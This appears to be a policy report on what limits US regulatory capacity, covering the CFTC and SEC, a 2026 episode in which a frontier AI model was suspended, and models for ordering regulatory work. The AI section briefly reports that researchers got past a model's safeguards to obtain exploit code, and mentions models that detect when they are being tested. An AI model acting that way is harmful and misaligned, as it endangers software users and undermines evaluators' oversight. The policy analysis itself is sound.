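| Limit | What to expect if it binds | What more staff would do |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Long queues; staff busy with other duties; output rises once new staff have trained | A lot |
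| Political will | Output changes within weeks of a change of leader, mostly on subjects the new leader cares about | Very little |
| Legal authority | Defeats in court; agencies stretch old statutes or rely on voluntary schemes | Very little |
| Knowledge | Delay even at well-funded agencies; experts disagree about what to measure | Little, until research catches up |
| Industry opposition | Drafts weaken before they become final; rules the industry wants move quickly | Some, by helping rules survive lawsuits |

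Earlier cases fit these patterns fairly well. The Commerce Department lost control of radio in 1926 because it lacked authority, and Europe's AI standards were late partly because of a lack of knowledge.

An annual total of rules or cases usually doesn't help distinguish between the five explanations, because all of them can produce a low number. Timing and pattern are more useful, since hiring and training take a year or more, while a new chair can drop a whole category of cases in an afternoon.

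### The futures regulator

The CFTC seems at first to be limited simply by a lack of staff. Its work is growing because it claims sole authority over prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, and it would also oversee much of the crypto market under the stalled Clarity Act. At the end of 2025 it had 21 percent fewer staff than its average over the previous ten years, according to NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026). Its enforcement actions that year were nearly 80 percent below the annual average for the previous decade.

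These falls are very different in size. Suppose that 100 staff normally bring 100 actions a year. In 2025, 79 staff brought about 20 actions, a quarter of the usual rate per person. At the usual rate, they would have brought 79. The loss of staff would therefore explain 21 of the 80 missing actions, and the other 59 need a different explanation.

The staffing figures are a bit uncertain. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, put the loss at about 25 percent since the start of 2025, according to Reuters' *Senate Democrat calls for probe of US derivatives regulator’s staff cuts* (2026). NPR reports a fall of 22 percent between January 2024 and January 2025. If both were right, staffing would have fallen by more than 40 percent, which is hard to reconcile with staffing only 21 percent below average, so NPR's dates may be a year off. With a loss of 25 percent,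 output per employee would still have fallen by nearly three quarters.

Staff losses could explain the whole drop if nearly everyone who left had worked in enforcement. If a quarter of the agency's staff worked there and every departure came from that group, enforcement would have lost 84 percent of its people. Losses that concentrated are unlikely, though enforcement probably did lose more than its share. NPR reports that the agency forced out dozens of enforcement lawyers in 2025, and one former lawyer thinks it targeted some of the best.

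Vacant commissioner seats don't explain it either. All five commissioners from the start of 2025 had left by the end of the year, and one of them, Caroline Pham, ran the CFTC alone from September to December, according to Paul Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. But the agency had only two commissioners in late 2021 and early 2022 and still brought many fraud and record-keeping cases, as Mondaq's *Shifting Enforcement Priorities at the CFTC and the SEC* points out.

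Former staff blame the leadership. Jeff Le Rich, an enforcement lawyer at the agency from 2005 to 2025, told NPR that the new administration wanted to show results to the crypto industry and punished some of the people who had brought cases against the industry. Joe Konizeski, whom the agency forced out after 26 years, said Pham had told staff that they were closing all their crypto cases. Pham has since joined MoonPay, a crypto company, and didn't respond to NPR.

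People who lost their jobs may be biased, but other evidence supports their account. Pham's successor, Michael Selig, celebrated the enforcement slowdown at a White House event in August 2026. The agency also had time for the industry's requests. On 29 May it approved the first regulated perpetual futures contract in the United States, a bet on bitcoin's price with no expiry date, according to Digital Today (2026).

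The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in the year to September 2025, down from 583 the year before, and it filed more than half of them before President Trump took office on 20 January, according to Foley & Lardner (2026). So it filed at most 227 in the remaining 254 days, a daily rate more than 40 percent below the previous year's average. Some of that drop reflects a rush to file before the inauguration, which the SEC's new leaders have criticised. But the SEC also began dropping crypto cases in February 2025, which it called a "necessary course correction", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The change came within weeks and fell mainly on one industry, as we would expect if the SEC's willingness to enforce had changed rather than its capacity.

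The CFTC did not directly answer the claim that it had punished staff. Its spokesman told NPR that some employees had chosen to leave public service and that the agency was on track to hire roughly 100 people by the end of 2026. The agency had earlier said that it had enough resources, partly because of AI. Yet Banking Dive reported that it was offering buyouts and early retirement as late as June.

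Warren asked GAO in July to investigate. GAO agreed, but it had to gather staff first and planned to start in December. Its inquiry covers the staff cuts, so it may show how much capacity the agency lost, but probably not why the agency's leaders brought so few cases with the people who remained.

### When cuts are deliberate

Will and capacity are hard to separate at the CFTC because the same leaders controlled both. Leaders who want fewer cases can tell lawyers to stop bringing them, dismiss the lawyers, or both. Some lawyers then leave on their own. One told NPR that many colleagues left because enforcement had clearly stopped being a priority. The lack of will thus reduced output both directly and by shrinking the staff.

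As an example of the second effect, Konizeski says the staff shortage made the agency drop a foreign-exchange case against WorldWideMarkets, which it had accused of defrauding users of millions. The case had little to do with crypto, so leaders who merely wanted to please the crypto industry had no obvious reason to drop it.

This also limits what a researcher can learn by comparing staff numbers with case numbers. The savings-bank office that moved to Dallas lost staff for reasons unrelated to how strictly anyone wanted to supervise, so the effect of the loss was fairly clear. At the CFTC, the leaders' preferences account for part of the apparent effect of staffing. A simple comparison would imply that enforcement actions fall by nearly 4 percent for each 1 percent of staff lost, which almost certainly overstates what more hiring would achieve.

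The planned hundred hires are a decent test. If staff numbers recover in 2027 and enforcement doesn't, the main limit was willingness to enforce. If enforcement recovers along with staff, capacity mattered more than it now seems, unless the new people work mainly on product approvals.

Deliberate cuts also outlast the leaders who make them. A future chair who wants to police crypto and prediction markets could change the agency's priorities on the first day, but replacing a lawyer with twenty years' experience would take much longer. Capacity would then bind, even though it was not the main limit in 2025. The same could happen at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the administration tried to shut down. GAO published an initial report in February 2026 on the bureau's ability to carry out its legal duties, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *In Response to Warren, Kim,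 Waters Request* (2026).

### Frontier AI in the summer of 2026

The US government acted on frontier AI that summer much faster than the CFTC has acted on anything in its record. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House prepared an executive order in response, then withdrew it when technology executives had already assembled for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). The version President Trump signed on 2 June was friendlier to the industry than leaked drafts, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*.

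*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

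The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it was unclear who would pay for the new tasks. The Treasury, which was to lead a clearinghouse for software flaws, hadn't specifically requested funds for it in 2027.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its new model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

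The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. The company had an interest in that result, and the government published nothing to check it against.

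Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique, and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious use. He added that the department could reimpose the controls.

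### Spare capacity or a way round?

The whole episode took 19 days, while the OCC needed 460 for its main stablecoin rule. The difference is weak evidence that the government had spare capacity for AI, because the first step took only a letter. The department probably relied on a 2018 export control law that lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips to China, but never so broadly. A private letter needs no published proposal, comment period or public explanation, the steps that took up most of the OCC's 460 days. Stopping one product is also far less work than writing a rule that defines what is acceptable for every developer.

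The 18 days of review needed more capacity, and the government apparently had enough, even though it was considering another model, GPT-5.6, in the same weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

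By a rough estimate, the number of models need not overwhelm reviewers. Suppose developers submit 20 covered models a year and each review takes the full 30 days. By Little's law, the average number under review at once is 20 × 30/365, or about 1.6. Reviewers are more likely to struggle with the depth of each review, particularly when a model can detect that it is being tested.

The June episode is better evidence that the administration could work around the lack of a licensing statute than that it had spare capacity. Another Just Security article argues that the White House could not have created a mandatory licence by executive order without a statute behind it, and that courts would have quickly stopped an attempt. Congress had passed no such statute. Export controls gave the administration a similar power over one company without that order or a new statute.

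The workaround shows only that the usual route was unattractive, not that Congress was short of time. People bypass a blocked stage whether the cause is a full calendar, a disagreement or their own preference for acting alone. Here, the president's own order had rejected licensing ten days earlier, so he was not waiting for Congress to finish a licensing bill, and the parties also disagreed about what a federal AI law should contain.

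Critics on the left and right describe the result similarly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. OpenAI complied with a request, not an order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

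### What the workaround cost

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

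Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and might help attackers. But a government can keep the tests secret and still publish a simple screen, based for example on computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, worries that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a competitor of a company in which the president's family has invested. He doesn't claim that either has happened, but if the rules are unpublished, outsiders couldn't tell. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models but require disclosure and court review.

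The loss of legal certainty affected companies more directly. By late June, some people in an industry that had backed Trump's hands-off approach longed for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also offered government evaluators computing power for their research and staff to work alongside them.

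That offer suggests that companies will pay to get past the limit, as Brazilian borrowers did. It is weak evidence of a staff shortage, because Anthropic had just lost its main product for nearly three weeks and would have paid for almost anything that made a repeat less likely. These companies seem to lack clear rules most of all.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco describe how the Dominican Republic got around its binding constraint with modest reforms and grew fast for more than a decade despite weak institutions. Those institutions mattered little at first, but they became the constraint as the economy grew, and a banking crisis ended the boom in 2002. Private letters may likewise work for AI until a company sues, a court asks for reasons or a new administration throws them out.

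They also work only on some models. Anthropic could turn Fable off because it ran the model on servers under its control. No letter can recall an open-weight model once it is public, because users download it and run it themselves. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Hiring more testers wouldn't widen that path.

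A lack of knowledge probably did as much harm in June as a lack of law. The order required agencies to work out what counted as a dangerous model, but the Commerce Department acted ten days later, before they had an answer. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is, so governments have no standard for when to step in. In May, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a technology industry source had questioned what expertise the Treasury had to lead on AI security flaws.

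The order does begin to fill this gap. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the order's benchmark is the groundwork a mandatory system would need. The government has therefore been building capacity for such a system, even though the order rules one out.

### Verdicts for AI, biotechnology and finance

The table applies the tests to the United States at the end of 2026. Each cell shows the limit that most likely binds. Confidence is "high" when at least two kinds of evidence agree, "medium" when the evidence is good but has an important gap, and "low" when the judgment rests on one case or mostly on reasoning.

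| Stage | AI | Biotechnology | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Disagreement and lack of will (high) | Little binds, since existing law covers most products (medium) | Disagreement, for crypto markets (high) |
| Rules and guidance | Legal authority (high) | Little binds so far (low) | Partly capacity, partly priorities (medium) |
| Review before release or licensing | Knowledge first, then specialist staff (medium) | Capacity (medium) | Probably capacity (low) |
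| Supervision and enforcement | Legal authority, since few federal duties exist to enforce (medium) | Capacity, for monitoring after approval (low) | Will; capacity if the will returns (high for will, medium for the rest) |
| Incidents | Capacity, for software flaws (high) | No clear sign of a limit (low) | Capacity, for scarce cryptographers (medium) |

The camel test is most useful for statutes. If floor time were the limit, measures that need little of it would pass and those that need a lot would fail. But the stablecoin law needed plenty of floor time and passed, because enough senators from both parties wanted it. The Clarity Act got floor time and lost. General safety duties for frontier AI have neither floor time nor an agreed text. The main difference between these measures is how much lawmakers agree on them, so a longer Senate calendar would probably change little.

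Industry opposition is a weaker explanation. Banks helped stall the Clarity Act, but the crypto industry spent heavily to support it. In AI, lobbying probably softened the June order, yet some developers now want binding rules and still don't have them.

**Rules and guidance.** The financial regulators' delays look most like an ordinary capacity shortage, because the regulators had clear authority, a deadline and a subject they understood. But the evidence for capacity is only partial, since the Federal Reserve took seven months longer than the OCC to publish proposals under the same law. AI agencies have no comparable statute to turn into rules, so nobody can tell yet whether they would also be late.

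Biotechnology passes more of the tests for a capacity limit than any other field. FDA reviews became faster when the agency gained staff, companies pay large sums for an earlier place in the queue, and the agency now has more than a thousand vacancies. The case for a capacity limit is still only medium in strength because the best study of staff and review times ends in 2000, and the agency has changed a lot since then. Faster reviews may also require rare skills that the FDA can't get just by filling vacancies.

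For AI models the first limit is knowledge, since extra staff can't yet tell how a model that recognises a test will behave afterwards.

Enforcement at the CFTC and the SEC fell soon after the leadership changed, most clearly in crypto. This is enough for high confidence that the main limit was willingness to enforce, though the loss of staff also mattered. For AI, the federal government can still use general laws against fraud and unfair business practices, so it doesn't completely lack authority.

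**Incidents.** The software-flaw database is the clearest case of a capacity limit in the table. NIST can't keep up with incoming flaws, although its leaders wanted to clear the backlog and needed no new law to do it.

These verdicts wouldn't apply to every government. The European Union has a binding AI law and an office to enforce it but lacks technical standards, which suggests that it is short of knowledge rather than authority.

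Some of the American verdicts will be tested from January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers of Congress and the Senate has about as many hours of floor time as before. If Congress then passes safety duties for frontier AI, the earlier obstacle will have been the majority rather than a shortage of floor time. A failure to pass them would be less informative, because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has rejected licensing. The stablecoin law also takes effect that month. If many licence applications are then approved by default because regulators are late, capacity is a bigger problem in finance than the table suggests.

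## Deciding what to regulate first and what to leave

When an office lacks the capacity to handle every file at once, it can still choose which to take next. Choosing a better order won't let it finish more files in a year, but it can reduce the harm that builds up while files wait.

### Ranking files by the cost of delay

In 1956, W. E. Smith worked out the best order for a single office to handle its files. For each file, the office divides the estimated harm from a month's delay by the months of work the file needs, then starts with the file that has the highest result. Queueing theorists call this Smith's rule or the cμ rule, where c is the harm from a month's delay and μ is the number of such files the office could finish in a month.

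Suppose a hypothetical regulatory office is considering three rules. One would require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, another would set reserve requirements for stablecoins, and the third would require AI developers to report serious incidents.

| File | Cost of a month's delay | Months of work | Cost divided by months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 9 | 3 | 3 |
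| Stablecoin reserves | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AI incident reporting | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Each technology causes harm until the office finishes regulating it, so its total harm is its monthly harm multiplied by the number of months until then.

| Order | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's rule: DNA, stablecoins, AI | 9×3 + 4×5 + 6×11 | 113 |
| Costliest delay first: DNA, AI, stablecoins | 9×3 + 6×9 + 4×11 | 125 |
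| Longest file first: AI, DNA, stablecoins | 6×6 + 9×9 + 4×11 | 161 |

The office finishes everything after 11 months whichever order it chooses.

*Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues, 2020) proves the rule by swapping neighbouring files. In the second row, moving stablecoins ahead of AI delays the AI file by two months, which adds 12 to the total, and brings the stablecoin file forward by six, which takes off 24. The net reduction of 12 is the whole difference between 125 and 113. Any order that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair whose swap would lower the total, so it can't be the best order.

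The delay costs will always be guesses, but the order stays the same even if they are fairly far off. DNA screening stays first as long as its delay cost is above 6, and AI reporting moves up only if its delay cost is above 12, twice the guess. People disagree about the dangers of AI by much more than a factor of two, so AI reporting could belong higher in the order.

"Months of work" should mean time at the stage where files wait for the same staff. If an agency spends a year drafting a rule that White House reviewers can check in two weeks, only the two weeks count in the White House queue.

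An office can often reduce harm further by splitting a long file in two. For example, a bare duty to report AI incidents might take two months and prevent 5 of the 6 units of monthly harm, while detailed definitions and forms might take the other four months and prevent the remaining unit. If the office handles the bare duty second and the details last, total harm falls from 113 to 91.

### When the order changes

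The simple rule assumes that delay costs the same every month. But if AI incidents become more serious as models improve, the cost of having no reporting rule will rise. If that cost starts at 6 a month and grows by 1 each month, finishing the AI file before the stablecoin file costs 165.5 in total, against 173.5 in the reverse order, so AI reporting moves up to second place.

*LookAhead* (Gurushankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for how far ahead an office should look when new files keep arriving. It covers two types of file, one whose delay cost rises over time and one whose delay cost is constant. The office should rank files of the rising type by their expected cost at a future time. On average, that time is 1/(c − a) years away, where c is how many such files the office can finish in a year and a is how many arrive, which is the same as the earlier formula for the average wait.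 An office that can finish two such files a year and receives one should look about a year ahead.

Irreversible harm needs a different correction. If a month without a rule lets something spread that will do half a unit of harm a month for the next ten years, the delay causes 60 units of harm, not half a unit. An example might be a developer publishing a dangerous open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Files like this belong near the front of the queue even when little harm is visible yet.

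When a delay cost is uncertain, the office can start with the average and update it. Say the delay cost of AI reporting has a one-in-three chance of being 16 units a month and a two-in-three chance of being 1, which averages 6. DNA screening goes first in either case, so the office has three months to find out more before it must choose what comes next. If the delay cost turns out to be 16, the office puts AI reporting ahead of stablecoins and saves 8 units.

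Lee and Vojnovic (2021), in *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs*, studied the harder case in which the scheduler learns the costs only by watching files wait. In their solution, the office may switch between files during a short learning period, then commits to one file at a time. An office that commits immediately risks spending months on a low-priority file. One that keeps alternating between two six-month files finishes both after about a year, when it could have finished one after six months.

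Some files depend on others. If the DNA rule can't work until the office has written a technical standard for screening software, and the standard takes two months and prevents no harm by itself, Smith's rule would put the standard last and delay the DNA rule until then. Lawler and colleagues show that the office should treat such a pair as one file. Its ratio is 9 divided by 5 months, or 1.8, so the pair goes after stablecoins but before AI reporting.

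When files have legal deadlines, the best order depends on the aim. To keep the longest overrun as short as possible, an office should take the file with the earliest deadline first, a rule J. R. Jackson published in 1955. The rule can also show whether the office has enough capacity. If all the files were there at the start and an office working in deadline order still misses a deadline, no other order would have met them all.

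### The case for waiting

Regulators should perhaps leave some issues alone permanently. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. If a company can build a factory now or next year, the option to wait is valuable because the company will know more about demand next year. A regulator has a similar option, and gives it up by writing a rule.

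A made-up example shows when this matters. A rule would cost an industry 10, which it can never recover. There is an even chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the rule would prevent 25 of harm. Acting now is worth 25/2 − 10 = 2.5 on average, so a government might think it should act. But if it waits a year and learns whether the danger is real, it can regulate only when it needs to. Call the harm that the rule then comes too late to prevent L. Waiting is worth

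(25 − 10 − L) / 2

When L is 4, waiting is worth 5.5, more than twice the value of acting now. When L is above 10, acting now is better. Whether to wait depends on how much the government will learn by waiting and how much damage the delay will do. Waiting also frees staff for other work, but even a government with unlimited staff would sometimes wait.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes the same argument to the White House science office and calls the policy strategic forbearance. It points out that customers abandon a failed product, but a failed rule stays in force until an agency changes it. Its best example is private space travel. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing rules to protect passengers for several years, unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing, and the FAA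 still licensed launches and protected people on the ground. ICLE credits this policy with helping a large industry grow.

The learning period for commercial spaceflight is a weaker precedent for delaying AI regulation than it looks. Its passengers were a small number of adults who had agreed to the risk, whereas people harmed by AI often won't have chosen to use it. Congress also kept extending the period. It did so in 2015, the year after a pilot died in a test flight, and again in 2024, this time until 2028. The delay was supposed to lead to better rules, but an industry that has done well without rules has a good reason to ask for more delay.

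A ban on regulating differs from a decision to wait because it removes the option to act later. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht objects that the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025, would have stopped lawmakers from regulating even though they might need to act urgently at any point.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) take a middle position of avoiding overregulation now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. This seems the best version of the argument, because keeping the option to regulate later is of little use if an agency lacks the staff to do it.

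### Relying on the law that already exists

Dickinson makes a stronger claim in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), that most new technologies never need their own law. He argues that people tend to greet an invention with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and traces this pattern from the printing press to AI. He prefers general law, such as the rules on negligence, contracts and fraud, because it already covers inventions nobody has thought of yet. Lawmakers writing for one technology have to guess how it will develop, and the largest companies have the most influence over the text. The resulting law hurts small companies most. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, two small networks struggled with the rule: Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply.

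General law takes very little of legislators' attention, and it treats companies with and without lobbyists alike. But it mostly applies after harm has happened, and someone has to show in court who caused it. That works for a defective car but poorly for a pandemic started with mail-order DNA, since no company could pay the damages. In 2025, Dickinson and his co-author Frazier allowed for narrow, temporary statutes where AI creates new systemic risks.

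Existing law also creates work for agencies when it doesn't fit a new technology, as they found under the 1986 biotechnology framework. American car safety standards assume a driver who brakes with a foot. According to ICLE, General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018, and the safety agency took 15 months to begin asking for public comments. The company withdrew its request in 2020, before the agency had made a decision. The old standards overloaded the agency even though Congress had passed nothing new.

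### The cost of entrenchment

Technology can be hard to reverse, just as the argument for waiting says law is. In *The right way to regulate AI*, Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, gives the example of social media. Many people now worry that it harms children's mental health, but the platforms are so widespread that no simple rule would fix the problem. The difficulty of controlling a technology once it is widespread is the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, and it was also the problem with excluding derivatives from regulation in 2000.

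In the option example, entrenchment makes L larger, because L includes both the harm done during the year of waiting and any later harm that the rule can no longer prevent once businesses and habits have grown up around the technology. If L is 12, waiting is worth only 1.5 and the government should act now, even though it doesn't know whether the danger is real.

People who favour waiting and people who favour acting early therefore disagree mostly about whether a bad law or a bad technology is harder to undo. A legislature can make a law easier to undo. If repeal after a year would recover 6 of the 10 that the rule costs, acting now is worth 5.5, and waiting is better only when L is below 4.

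### Slowing the technology while people learn

Regulators could also slow the technology itself. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The paper's example is a school system that can't remove chatbots after finding that they harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

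A sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [ O / (ρ − g) + (D − N) / (ρ − G) ]

The left side is the sector's gain this year, which is the output with the new technology (N) minus the output with the old one (O). On the right, μ is the chance that the new technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology. The square brackets hold the present value of what a stuck sector loses, which is the old output it can't go back to plus the amount by which the yearly damage (D) exceeds the new output. Future money is discounted at the yearly rate ρ, and the old and new technologies improve at rates g and G.

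Over time μ falls and N pulls ahead of O, so each sector eventually meets the condition, the least dangerous first. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting slowly and then speeding up.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent chance that the new technology is the kind that causes a disaster, an average of 20 years before the disaster happens, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table applies their condition to two growth rates for the new technology.

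| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors using it after 20 years | 3% | 5% |
| Sectors using it after 40 years | 78% | 30% |
| All sectors using it | After about 43 years | After about 59 years |

Surprisingly, people should adopt the better technology more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little. But when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

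At the slower growth rate, no sector should adopt for about the first 18 years. That is reasonable only because people in the model learn about the danger simply as time passes. In reality people learn a lot from using a technology, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge, so these figures shouldn't be read as a timetable. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning. They find that when the regulator doesn't know what a company knows or wants, the safest policy is to cap how fast the technology can scale up and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They add that slowing down gives governments time to write legal rules, so a speed limit could directly relieve a shortage of bandwidth.

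A cap on how far companies can scale up a technology would also use some regulatory capacity, because someone has to set it, measure how far each company has scaled up, and revise the limit with every new finding. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should do this. Companies could also move to a country without a cap. A version that takes less work, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets sectors with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely and bars the rest until a set date. Officials have to sort the sectors only once, though they need a rough idea of which are dangerous. The EU did roughly the opposite when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI, because those systems can spread before the rules apply.

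*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that the regulator decide product by product. The regulator would allow some AI systems to be released immediately and send others to limited testing, then release or withdraw them depending on the results. The American scheme for testing frontier models is similar, but voluntary.

### Tools that save attention

Legislators and agencies have several ways to give each technology less attention. All of them hand work to somebody else or postpone it, and they fail when the people left with the work cannot do it.

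Regulators use the least capacity when they apply a general duty that already exists. In 2025 California began enforcing regulations on AI in hiring under its existing employment discrimination law. According to ICLE, employers must keep the relevant records for four years and are responsible for discriminatory results even if they bought the software from someone else. The state didn't have to decide which kinds of software are dangerous. But a duty that depends on complaints does little if nobody complains, and a rejected applicant may never know that software made the decision.

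Delegating broadly to agencies saves a legislature floor time. Congress did this for stablecoins in 2025, and the work then had to wait its turn at the agencies. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a vague grant of power also invites lawsuits.

Sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, appeal to people who worry that bad laws last too long. ICLE wants them in all future AI regulation. In the option example, they are a way to recover part of the 10. But the legislature has to find time for every renewal. If it passes four five-year laws a year and renews them all, it has four renewals a year from the sixth year and eight from the eleventh. It may also let a good law lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, expired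 at the end of September 2025, though Congress hadn't concluded that it was a bad law. The government shut down the next day, and the protections came back in November with the bill that ended the shutdown.

Dickinson and Frazier also recommend sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the government is ready to enforce it. The European Commission wanted something similar for the high-risk AI duties, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Their position was reasonable, because a slow standards committee could have delayed the duties for years, and many of its members work for companies that the duties would bind.

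Thresholds let officials leave a subject alone until a set condition is met. California's frontier AI law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the state can leave small developers alone. Dickinson and Frazier expect thresholds like this to catch far more models than lawmakers intended as computing gets cheaper. Missing a dangerous model would be a worse error, and that could happen if developers find ways to train capable models with less computing.

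Incident reports are a better trigger in principle because they measure harm more directly, but they work only if companies file them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, finds important limits in the EU's reporting duty. It urges regulators to interpret the duty in light of its purpose, so that events like a recent one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, don't go unreported.

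Governments can also write rules before a crisis and activate them when it comes. An EU regulation on emergencies in the single market, which began to apply in May 2026, does this for disruptions like the border closures and shortages of the Covid pandemic. It sets out what the Commission and national governments may do, and the Council decides when an emergency has begun. Because the difficult drafting is done in advance, leaders with only a few hours to act can focus on whether to activate the rules.

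Smith's rule can rank rules prepared for a possible crisis if officials multiply the harm the rules would prevent by the chance of the crisis. If a crisis has a 2 percent chance of happening in any month and prepared rules would prevent 300 units of harm, each month without them adds an expected 6 units of harm, as much as the delay to AI incident reporting in the example. Prepared rules tend to fit the last crisis, though, and somebody has to keep them up to date. In June 2026 the American government had nothing prepared when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its new models. Even a few pages on how serious a bypass must be to justify an order, who decides and when the order lapses would have spared both sides some of the confusion.

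## Adding capacity and speeding up the work

Besides choosing which files to take first, a government can try to finish more of them, which requires adding people, handing part of the work to someone else, or spending less time on each file. The lead times below are rough estimates.

| Way to add capacity | Lead time | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring with special pay | Months to recruit, often a year before new staff are fully useful | High per person, from taxes | The best people leave for industry |
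| Industry fees | A new law, then the hiring time | Falls on companies | The agency favours the work that companies pay for |
| Shared expert team | Years to build, days to lend someone out | One payroll for many agencies | Every agency waits for the same people |
| Regulatory sandbox | Months | Many staff hours per company | Few companies benefit |
| Private auditors | About 18 months in Illinois | Falls on companies | Auditors want to please their customers |
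| AI tools | Weeks to install, longer to test | Usually low | Errors that nobody has time to catch |

### Hiring people who can judge the technology

Special pay would be a small expense for a large agency. Fifty engineers at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which is about 0.2% of the FDA's budget of roughly $7 billion but more than CAISI got from Congress in its first year.

Recruiting them is harder, partly because the officials who screen applications often can't tell which applicants are good. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, describes the case of Jack Cable, who in 2017 beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws. The team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job. The personnel officer saw no connection between the programming tools listed on his résumé and the job description, and rejected him in the first round.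 When the team intervened, the personnel office advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and apply again. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in.

Cohen and Levinthal would have predicted this, since people need expertise to recognise it in others. The remedy, which is cheap, is to let specialists assess the candidates. The federal personnel office and the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, tried this, and the quality of the hires improved. Many officials wrongly believe that this practice is illegal.

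Better recruiting doesn't help much if people are leaving faster than they arrive. At an event in July 2025, one speaker described "more of an exodus" than an inflow of people who understand AI, according to Government Executive (2025). The shortage began before the recent cuts. Few agencies had the money and expertise to finish an AI project, according to a panel article from the National Academy of Public Administration (2023).

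### Who should pay?

Fees let an agency grow without competing for tax money, and they sped up the FDA's reviews. The details of a fee matter more than its size. A fee law for AI should state that the money can also pay for supervision after release, which the FDA's first fees couldn't fund.

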